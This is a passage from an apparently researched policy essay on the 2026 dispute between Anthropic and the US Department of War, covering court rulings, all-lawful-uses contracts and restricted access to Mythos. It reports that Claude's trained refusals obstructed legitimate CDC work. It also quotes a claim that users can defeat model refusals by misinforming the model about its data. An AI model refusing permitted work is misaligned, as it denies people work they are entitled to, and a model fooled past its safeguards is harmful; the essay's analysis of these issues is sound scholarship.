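Anthropic had trained the model for the general public, so the agency ran into the same refusals as everyone else, despite its legitimate purpose. Anthropic did not have to decide to block it. The problem took some time to fix. In an email during the negotiations with Michael, which began in December, Anthropic described it as "almost resolved".

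The CDC episode shows that trained refusals can obstruct a government without anyone intending it, and that the customer may have to wait for the developer to fix the problem. It is much weaker evidence about military operations, because the Department uses different models under looser terms and tests them first. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, since a saboteur would want the fault to go unnoticed and the CDC could see that Claude was refusing.

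### A question about an operation

Both courts also considered a disagreement over a military operation abroad. Michael stated that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to one of the Department's software suppliers. In the D.C. Circuit's view, this dispute had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform.

Lin considered it much less significant. The government's evidence did not show whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the work, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. Michael's memo described the use as "clearly permitted" by the terms, so the Department seems to have had little doubt about what they meant.

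The Department could still have doubted what Anthropic would do. A remark from an executive can worry a commander if the company has real control over a system, even when the contract is clear. This gives Ukrainian officers good reason to pay attention to Musk's moods. Such remarks should have mattered less from Anthropic, which lacked control over models it had delivered. But when Michael wrote the memo, he seems to have believed that the company could disable Claude during an operation, and his alarm makes sense given that belief. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if the Department had told it about the accusation beforehand.

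### A telephone call for permission

Michael's most serious accusation was that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a declaration on 24 March, three weeks after the designation, he explained that he meant the real-time phone call for exceptions, which he said Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a meeting on 4 December 2025.

The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of one participant's recollection of a meeting, given during a lawsuit. After the meeting, the two sides exchanged emails and contract drafts for three months, and Lin found no sign in the government's record of any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy. If the company had seriously wanted a role in approving operations, it would probably have asked for one in writing. But Michael may well have remembered a real remark. An executive asked about an emergency in which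 a prohibition would lead to deaths might naturally answer that the Department should call the company.

If Anthropic did propose this, it was offering the Department more freedom while asking for more power itself. Under a fixed prohibition, Anthropic has no part in officers' decisions during an operation. With a system of exceptions, officers can do everything the prohibition allows, plus whatever Anthropic agrees to when they call. But someone at the company then has to judge the particular operation, probably using secret information and with very little time, and officers have a reason to stay on good terms with that person.

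Musk was in this position in September 2022, when Ukraine asked him to extend Starlink coverage for its attack on Sevastopol. A supplier who takes such a call is making a decision about the operation whether it says yes or no. In Pettit's terms, the company would be a body that considers each case and does as it thinks best, rather than a lifeguard with a short list of duties. Hegseth's complaint about a veto over operations therefore fits case-by-case approval much better than it fits a rule.

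Anthropic would have been in a weaker position than Musk in one important way. Coverage at Sevastopol required SpaceX to act, but Anthropic could only give permission under the contract. If nobody had answered the telephone, officers could have used Claude anyway, unless its training made it refuse, and argued about the breach later.

The two sides could also have allowed for emergencies without requiring the government to call the company. The contract could have listed the emergencies, or let a senior official declare one and explain it to Congress afterwards. Either arrangement would have kept the flexibility and left the decision with someone who answers to the public.

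### Was it a veto?

Anthropic did not have a veto over what the government did, because the government could stop using Claude. The best evidence is how quickly much of it did so. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration announced that its AI service would suspend Anthropic's models, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to them. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department leave, and when Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, she said the Department remained free to choose other AI providers.

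These departures show that agencies could do without Claude, though they may have switched to worse tools. The military evidently found Claude harder to give up. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months, and the 180-day removal order implies that he expected removal to take a while. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would make little sense if he thought he could easily buy an equivalent model.

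Claude was probably difficult for the Department to replace for some months, but the Department kept access to it throughout, since Anthropic could not withdraw the models and did not try to. The Department lacked only permission for the two prohibited uses. Anthropic's refusal would have been a veto over either use only if it had stopped something that the Department wanted to do and could not do with another developer's model, older software or its own staff. The District Court's account of the facts does not mention a surveillance programme or an autonomous weapon that was held up because the Department could not use Claude.

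The government can reply that it should not have to name a specific use. It wanted to be free to decide later, and a military that builds its systems around a model needs to know that it can use that model in unforeseen circumstances. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, argued that the military needs "full access to Anthropic's models" if they are part of its sensitive systems, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. This is a good reason to prefer another supplier, or to avoid building around a product with conditions attached. It shows that Anthropic's terms made Claude less useful to the Department, which Anthropic never denied, but not that they limited what the Department could do.

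Anthropic's power therefore looks more like agenda power than a veto. It offered Claude with two exceptions, and the Department accepted those terms for two years. The Department then set its own terms, under which Anthropic could either allow all lawful uses or be punished.

### Speech or a contract term?

Governments may generally choose their suppliers, but the First Amendment bars them from punishing a company for its opinions. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy about AI was protected speech, but they disagreed about whether the government had acted because of it.

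Lin thought it had. The same restrictions had been in place for two years without harming the relationship, and Hegseth raised a designation only after newspapers had reported the story. Trump and Hegseth made their announcements the day after Amodei's public refusal and attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric. Michael's memo listed an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had increased the risk.

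Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he observed that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had given it a large contract anyway. When Amodei published an essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the Department kept negotiating, and it acted only after the company finally turned down the term. Katsas considered the "pungent statements" in Hegseth's post a poor guide to whether the exclusion was lawful.

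The timing alone can't settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the government. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports Katsas, because it made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted all lawful uses. Lin replied that accepting would not have prevented the designation, because the government now claimed to fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. That seems doubtful, since Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, and the government's lawyers developed the argument about secret changes much later.

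Her conclusion is more persuasive about the rest of the government's response. A refused contract term might explain why the Department excluded Claude from its own systems, but not why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the Army could not use it to answer customers' emails. Lin and Katsas may disagree partly because Lin ruled on these broader measures as well as the designation, while Katsas was reviewing only an exclusion from the Department's supply chain.

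The government also cited a leaked internal memo in which Amodei accused the Department and OpenAI of telling "straight up lies" about their own agreement. The memo would have given an official who read it reason to trust Anthropic less, but the press published it on 4 March, the day after the determination, and Lin found no sign that the Department had known about it beforehand.

### What the state could do to its supplier

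Under its agreement with the Department, Anthropic stood to lose at most $200 million directly. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March, so no one could tell from the later figures what the measures would have done.

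Unlike the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, Hegseth could worsen Anthropic's position if it refused, which gave him much more bargaining power than an ordinary customer has. Anthropic refused anyway, perhaps because it expected the courts to intervene or valued its limits more than the money. A smaller company with the same convictions might not have survived long enough to learn whether the courts would intervene.

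Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Department's terms. If a state can force a company to do this, the company has no veto, however few rivals it has. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Act would have allowed it. Lin thought the threat undermined the designation that replaced it, since Anthropic could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. But it could be both, just as a town may depend on a water company it doesn't trust. The stronger objection to the designation is that someone who truly feared sabotage would not have suggested forcing an unwilling company to build the Department's models, since that would have given the company more reason to tamper with them.

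Lawfare, a publication on national security law, thought the use of Claude raised some real concerns about supplier reliability but judged that the designation exceeded what the statute allowed. Just Security called the ban on contractors "a government-compelled secondary boycott". That ban is the clearest example of the state going beyond its rights as a customer, because a customer can switch suppliers but has no comparable right to order others to do the same. Lin similarly distinguished the government's power to manage its own contracts from its sovereign power over everybody, and she placed these measures in the second category.

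She also thought that they were meant as a public example to deter other companies. Each developer that drops a prohibition for fear of the same treatment gives the state another supplier and further reduces what any remaining objector can prevent. The state can thus create the competition that makes a private veto impossible. But it then gets its choice of suppliers partly by intimidation, which should also worry republicans who object to a company's unchecked power over the state. Lovett's later view of domination, on which two equally fast gunslingers can each dominate the other, seems too generous to Anthropic, because the government's power to threaten the company's survival was greater than the company's power to withhold its next model.

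### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Courts are the main check on this power, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling would weaken that check. Under the 2018 Act, a supply chain risk exists if someone could sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this covers hostile acts. The majority relied on dictionary definitions to read "manipulate" as meaning only to arrange or control something skilfully. It concluded that the statute concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

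Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had told Anthropic's lawyer, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her opinion, quoted by CCIA, she argued that Congress had written the Act to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Department considers unreasonable. She thought the Act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated the First Amendment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarises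 court cases, wrongly reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition.

The wording of the Act partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, so it is natural to read it as covering similar acts. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and the majority can fairly say that Congress would have attached the word to the others if it had meant it to apply to them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks the statements members of Congress made about the threats they had in mind are a better guide than a dictionary.

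The majority treats motive as irrelevant, which resembles Pettit's view that a kind master is still a master. A supplier's good intentions do not make an army secure if the supplier can disable its tools. But Pettit would also ask how much power the supplier has and who can check it. A test that counts every enforceable restriction as manipulation leaves out both questions. It treats a developer that has only written two exceptions into a contract as the same sort of risk as one that can shut down a model in battle, and lets the Secretary decide which of them to exclude.

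The majority also accepted the Department's explanation for acting before Anthropic could respond. The 2018 Act normally requires notice first but lets an agency delay it for urgent national security reasons. It is hard to see why the Department could not wait for a reply when it was giving itself 180 days to remove the product, though it might have wanted to stop new offices from adopting Claude in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit had shown similar deference in April, when all three judges refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

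Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, either through the same panel or with all its active judges. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Ninth Circuit had put the government's appeal against Lin's March order on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit. The exclusion under the 2018 Act still stands, so the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, despite Lin's ruling against the broader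 measures. The government has kept working with Anthropic elsewhere, including on the company's Mythos model.

### Answers to the five questions

The Department could drop Claude, but it gave itself six months to do so and kept using the models it already had. Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days, although this does not show that they had an equally good substitute.

The Department and Anthropic were arguing about permission for future uses, not a particular programme, so it is unclear what the Department would have needed to achieve by other means. Anthropic's terms did not prevent the Department from using other software or its own staff for surveillance or weapons.

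Anthropic wrote the two prohibitions, and officials interpreted them day to day on systems the company could not see. The Department then tried to replace Anthropic's definitions with the law alone, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

Anthropic could not interfere with a Claude model while the Department was using it. It could train different restrictions into the next model, which the Department could test and reject. If Michael's account of the phone call is right, Anthropic also proposed to decide on exceptions during operations, but it was never given that role.

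No outside body could review Anthropic's decision to keep its prohibitions, though the Department could refuse to renew the contract and Congress could have passed a law. Americans whom the government might watch, and soldiers who might have used the weapons, had no formal say. Anthropic could challenge the government's response in court. One judge called the response illegal retaliation, and a divided panel upheld the Department's exclusion of Claude.

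## AI contracts that allow all lawful uses

Anthropic would not let the US Department of War use Claude for every lawful purpose, but three competitors agreed to allow all lawful uses of their models. Elon Musk's xAI agreed before the dispute peaked in late February 2026. OpenAI announced a deal hours after Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation, and Google followed in April. The terms of these deals gave the Department most of what it had asked Anthropic for. But an all-lawful-uses clause does not affect how a developer trains its models, so the developer still has some power over what the government can do with them.

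### From the January memorandum to Congress

The demand that AI contracts allow all lawful uses comes from one paragraph of the Department of War's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. Hegseth set a 180-day deadline for writing it into contracts, which passed on 8 July. It is not publicly clear whether the Department issued a standard clause by then, but it was already negotiating such terms with individual companies. In the same paragraph, Hegseth banned models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. He therefore wanted suppliers to give up their written limits and to give him some say over how they trained their models.

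The General Services Administration went further in its March draft for civilian agencies, then withdrew the broad licence in June. The draft would have overridden a supplier's own commercial terms. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to certify that the AI developer behind the tool complied with every provision, even though the company could not negotiate its own terms with that developer. The revision gives a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ends the contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal when Jenner & Block described it on 20 July.

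Congress can change what these contracts allow without amending them, because an all-lawful-uses clause stops covering a use once the law forbids it. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Under the draft, autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way for operators to intervene or stop them, and records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival Democratic bills.

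The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add AI safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would make the defence secretary write reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

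Gantt worried that private limits weaken the pressure for public ones. The Senate committee acted less than four months after the Anthropic dispute became public, so the company's refusal doesn't seem to have discouraged Congress from acting, though the war with Iran may have done as much as the dispute to get its attention.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The part of its agreement that OpenAI has published lets the Department use its models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It argues that the first is consistent with allowing all lawful uses because the Department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and agreed to make this explicit. It relies heavily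 on keeping its models in the cloud to prevent them from directing autonomous weapons.

The contract's wording on weapons is weaker than the red line. The Department may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Critics objected that the Department writes its own policy and so could remove the restriction. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published extract only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the 2023 directive that requires testing but not for the policies that require human control. The 2023 directive also requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

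OpenAI improved the contract's surveillance terms within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics noticed that this wording left out public information, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). On 2 March, OpenAI and the Department added a ban on the "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

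Some lawyers still doubted that the word "deliberate" offered enough protection, because an analyst who maps a foreign suspect's contacts might collect thousands of Americans' records without deliberately tracking any of them.

The amendment came close to what Anthropic had wanted. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei wrote in a leaked memo to his staff that the Department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". If he was right, the Department gave OpenAI a clause on bought data within days of refusing Anthropic one. The clauses may have differed in ways that mattered to the Department, but personal relations may have mattered too. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI official told employees that Amodei had offended the Department's leaders.

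Outsiders still cannot assess the whole agreement. OpenAI has not said what type of contract it signed, and Lawfare considers any analysis incomplete without that information and the full text. On 4 March, OpenAI's head of US national security policy said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated".

### "80% safety theater"

In the same memo, Amodei called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" when a military uses the model. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a human will approve a strike, whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans, and how the government got them. Users can also get round a refusal, often just by "misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". Fortune (2026) reported that the memo drew criticism even from people who had sympathised with Anthropic, and that Amodei apologised.

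OpenAI responds that it relies on its classifiers, cleared engineers and cloud-only deployment as well as the model itself. It argues that other developers have loosened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which it considers weaker protection.

Amodei's point about context is hard to answer with classifiers, because they can analyze only what passes through the system. OpenAI's engineers may know more about the context, but they cannot monitor every request from a large military.

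Cloud-only deployment is a better safeguard because it does not depend on what information the model has. It makes a fully autonomous weapon harder to build around OpenAI's model, though perhaps not impossible, because a satellite link like the one Ukraine's drones use could in principle carry instructions from a model in a data centre.

The criticism also applies to Anthropic. If OpenAI's technical safeguards are only 20 per cent real, that is still more than Anthropic had on the Department's networks, where it relied on its contract. Amodei could reply that clear wording matters more when nobody can enforce a limit technically, because officials who break a clear rule at least know they are breaking it.

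### Google and Project Maven

Google refused military work before Anthropic did. In 2018 its employees petitioned the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out building technology for weapons or surveillance, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

Google's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from building Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, and by March 2026 the US military was using Claude extensively in Palantir's Maven system during the war with Iran, as The Decoder reports.

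In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. According to The Next Web, Google confirmed on 28 April 2026 that the Department could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had asked its chief executive to refuse. Google had left Maven in 2018 but was now one of the companies that could help replace Claude.

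Google has not published its contract. According to Tom's Hardware, the agreement includes wording that the AI "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It also denies Google the right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires Google to help change the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the agreement's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses.

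Turner's description seems right if the press accounts are complete. The wording might still help an official argue against a surveillance programme, but Google apparently could not use it to stop one.

Google can still turn down particular jobs. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. It will supply a general model for any lawful purpose but will not build this weapon. The Next Web doubts that the distinction means much on a classified network, where Google may not know what officials do with Gemini.

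Much less is public about xAI. A defence official told Axios that the company had agreed to "all lawful use" and signed a deal for classified systems (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). xAI did not comment. Musk accepted this standard for his AI model in the same year that he restricted Ukraine's drones for breaking Starlink's terms.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
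|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
| Stated exclusions | Deliberate surveillance of Americans; directing autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, in weak wording | None reported |
| Control of safety systems | OpenAI | Google, which must adjust them on request | Not public |
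| Evidence | Published extracts | Press reports of the contract; Google confirmed the deal | A defence official |

In May the Defense Department, which also calls itself the War Department, listed eight companies that would supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Some may have agreed because they supported the policy or wanted the business. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that Google could also tell its staff that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026), seventeen former officials from both parties later warned that the court's ruling against Anthropic would "threaten all defense contractors". The number of companies that agreed therefore doesn't show how many would have accepted these terms if refusing had carried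 no such risks.

### What training still decides

Permission to use a model for a task is little help if the model does the task badly. Developers choose what data to train on, which skills to reward and what to test before release. A developer might put great effort into software and legal documents, because businesses pay for them, and almost none into radar images. A navy that buys the model may lawfully use it to read radar, but it will get poor answers. The developer has not refused any request, and the navy may not notice the problem if it has no better model for comparison.

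A developer exercises agenda power if it knowingly narrows the customer's options. For example, a company could leave material about tracking people out of a model's training so that the model would be bad at surveillance. That would limit the state much as a written prohibition does. If the model is bad at surveillance only because no business wanted the skill, the developer has still shaped the state's options, but it has not used its position to influence public policy. This follows Debnam's distinction between covert control and a general bias in the system.

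In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know what the proposer is offering them, but a state that buys a trained AI model may not know what it is getting. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, the contract might specify 10 while the AI model delivers 7, and the state might accept without realising that it could have got 9 elsewhere.

OpenAI openly claims part of this power, saying that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems under its agreement. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to CNN (2026). But he also told them that they had no say in whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026).

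Altman's two remarks are compatible if the safety systems enforce only general rules that the Department has accepted. They are harder to reconcile if OpenAI changes a classifier during a war and the change blocks something officers had relied on. OpenAI would then have more control over an operation, despite having agreed to all lawful uses, than Anthropic had with its two written prohibitions.

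Power of this kind is easier to hold to account than a written limit in one respect. The Department can test a model without the developer's help, and a failed test is better evidence than an executive's promise. A contract may forbid surveillance for years without anyone finding out whether the customer complies.

But tests only find the gaps that someone thought to look for. A developer can also introduce new ones with each release, and it may be impossible to tell whether it did so deliberately. The public is worse placed than the customer, since citizens cannot test a model on a secret network. Anthropic published its prohibitions, so critics could attack them and Congress could have overruled them by name. A legislature would find it much harder to overrule a weakness that nobody has described. On the whole, developers are harder to hold to account for trained limits than for contractual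 ones, even though an expert customer can sometimes detect a trained limit more easily than a breach of contract.

On 20 October the Department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers template language requiring suppliers to document that their models are truthful and ideologically neutral, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The templates carry out a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

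This could expose some deliberate steering, but it would not help the navy with its radar images, because a model can be politically neutral and still bad at a task. According to the guidance, a contractor that did not develop the model will usually have less information to give. The guidance also gives officials some power over training. A developer that wants government contracts has a reason to adopt the administration's idea of neutrality, and if it sells the same model to everyone, the public gets that version too. Voters can hold officials accountable, but they may also use these models to find out what the officials are doing.

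### Making models replaceable

The Department's main remedy for dependence on a supplier is to make models easy to replace. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told programme managers to buy AI systems with open connections between their parts, and with enough documentation for another firm to install a new part without the main contractor's help. The May announcement promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier.

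If all eight companies in that announcement supplied equally good models, each would have a power of 1/255 to prevent the state from acting, on Coleman's measure. The real figure is higher because several of them are better known for chips or cloud services than for leading AI models. With four equal suppliers, each would have a power of 1/15, which is still small. Being able to replace suppliers also protects the state if one goes bankrupt or falls behind, so it is useful even to a government that trusts them all.

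Keeping the ability to switch models has considerable drawbacks, though. Staff have to rewrite instructions and repeat tests when they change models, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. The Department must also clear and maintain spare models that it may never need. Systems designed to work with any model may not make full use of the best one. According to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, defence officials admitted to Axios in February, before Anthropic's final refusal, that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and they considered Grok less advanced and reliable.

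Spare models are less useful if they all have the same weaknesses. Suppose each of three models overlooks an important option one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it only one time in a thousand. But if the developers trained them on similar text in similar ways, all three might overlook it one time in ten. The Department could then replace one model with another and never discover the option they had all missed.

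The Department's hurry makes this harder. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If four suppliers each released a new model every two months, the Department would have 24 models a year to test. With each release, the developer could change what its model does well. Yet the Department's budget request cuts the proposed funding of its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Frequent updates reduce the harm when a supplier refuses to renew its contract, but without more testing they give developers more power through training.

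Replaceable models do not protect citizens who fear surveillance. Because officials can switch developers, they can more easily do whatever the law allows, including things that one developer would have refused. This strengthens democratic control if Congress has set adequate limits, but otherwise it mostly strengthens the executive. The best case for replaceability therefore depends on Congress finishing the work it started in the defence bill, and on someone having the time and money to test what the Department buys.

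### Answers to the five questions

The Department found other suppliers quickly. OpenAI signed within days of Anthropic's refusal, and Google within about two months. Moving the work to their models was harder, and officials expected replacing Claude to be difficult.

No developer with an all-lawful-uses clause is known to have blocked anything the Department wanted to do. If one model does a task badly, the Department can usually try another model, older software or its own staff, but only if it notices the problem.

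The Department set the main contract term, and the law now defines most of the permitted uses. OpenAI interprets its red lines when it decides what its classifiers flag, and every developer decides through training what its models can do well.

OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own safety systems, so it is technically able to interfere while the Department is using them. Its contract may restrict this, but the full text is secret. Google must change its safety settings on request. It is not publicly clear whether Google or xAI could cut off a model in use.

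The Department could probably sue over a breach of contract, but it would struggle to challenge a training decision it had not detected. People whose records the government searches are not parties to these contracts. They depend for protection on Congress and on whatever challenges to a secret programme the courts will hear.

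## Access to Anthropic's Mythos model

An all-lawful-uses clause governs what officials may do with a model they already have, but a developer can also choose who gets access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to a small group of organisations to find and fix security flaws. Two months later the US government made Anthropic switch off the model's successors for everyone.

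### The chosen partners

Mythos could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Criminals could use the same skill to break into systems, so Anthropic limited the model to partners in a defensive programme, also called Project Glasswing. The partners included 11 large organisations, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

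Anthropic chose the partners, and it gave a clearer criterion on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most partners, could affect more than 100 million people.

The April announcement named no government as a partner and mentioned only discussions with American officials, so most of what is known about government access comes from the press. Two sources told Axios (2026) in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, although the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps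 protect civilian networks, had received a briefing but, according to Axios, had no access. Other agencies wanted access, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks between the White House and Anthropic about terms.

The White House also told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The objections were partly about security. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that one official also feared the model would use up computing power the government needed, though Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint. A month later, the company admitted about twice as many organisations as it had planned, after what it described as weeks of close collaboration with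 the government and others.

Foreign governments' access to Mythos varied. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model in the spring, while Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, could not try it and was learning about it from conversations with Anthropic, The Decoder reported. Germany's chief banking supervisor urged the European Commission and EU governments to ask for access, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body to get it. The Financial Times reported that NATO would get it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The Free Press Journal listed India, France, Japan and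 several other countries as newly included, but Anthropic's own announcement names no countries, and access for an Indian company would not mean access for the Indian government.

### Offers that some states never received

The Department of War knew exactly which two uses of Claude Anthropic had forbidden, and it could object, look for another supplier or ask Congress for help. Governments outside Project Glasswing had no terms of use for Mythos that they could object to.

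In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer chooses the budget but every resident gets to vote on it. Anthropic could also choose which governments receive an offer. Suppose 20 governments want Mythos to protect their networks, and all of them would agree to use it only for defence. Anthropic makes five of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer on that condition, and they accept because nothing comparable is on sale. The other 15 get no access, although they would have accepted the same condition. Anthropic has more agenda power over these 15 than over the five, whose terms it sets, because the 15 cannot get the model on any terms unless the company decides to make them an offer.

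Governments without access to Mythos also have trouble working out what they are missing. Imagine a tax ministry whose software contains 100 serious flaws. Its staff and existing tools find 60, and Mythos would find 90. Without the model, the ministry can't tell whether five more flaws remain or 50, so it can't judge what access would be worth or how much to give up for it. After fixing the 60, officials might even conclude that the system is secure.

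Anthropic announced Mythos publicly, and European officials complained loudly, so this case differs somewhat from Springdale, where people with a grievance kept quiet. A developer that gave a powerful model to a few governments without announcing it would have much more power of this kind, because nobody else would know to ask for it.

Exclusion is less harmful than it first appears, because much of the world's software is shared. Once the makers of OpenBSD fixed the flaw that Mythos had found, every government using OpenBSD could install the repair. A tax ministry also benefits when Microsoft or Apple fixes a product it uses. But nobody in the programme will scan the ministry's own code. And until a repair is ready, the partners know about weaknesses in systems that outsiders are still running. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said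 that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. A foreign government might reasonably worry about these unrepaired flaws if the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, also has Mythos.

### The case for restriction and the choice of partners

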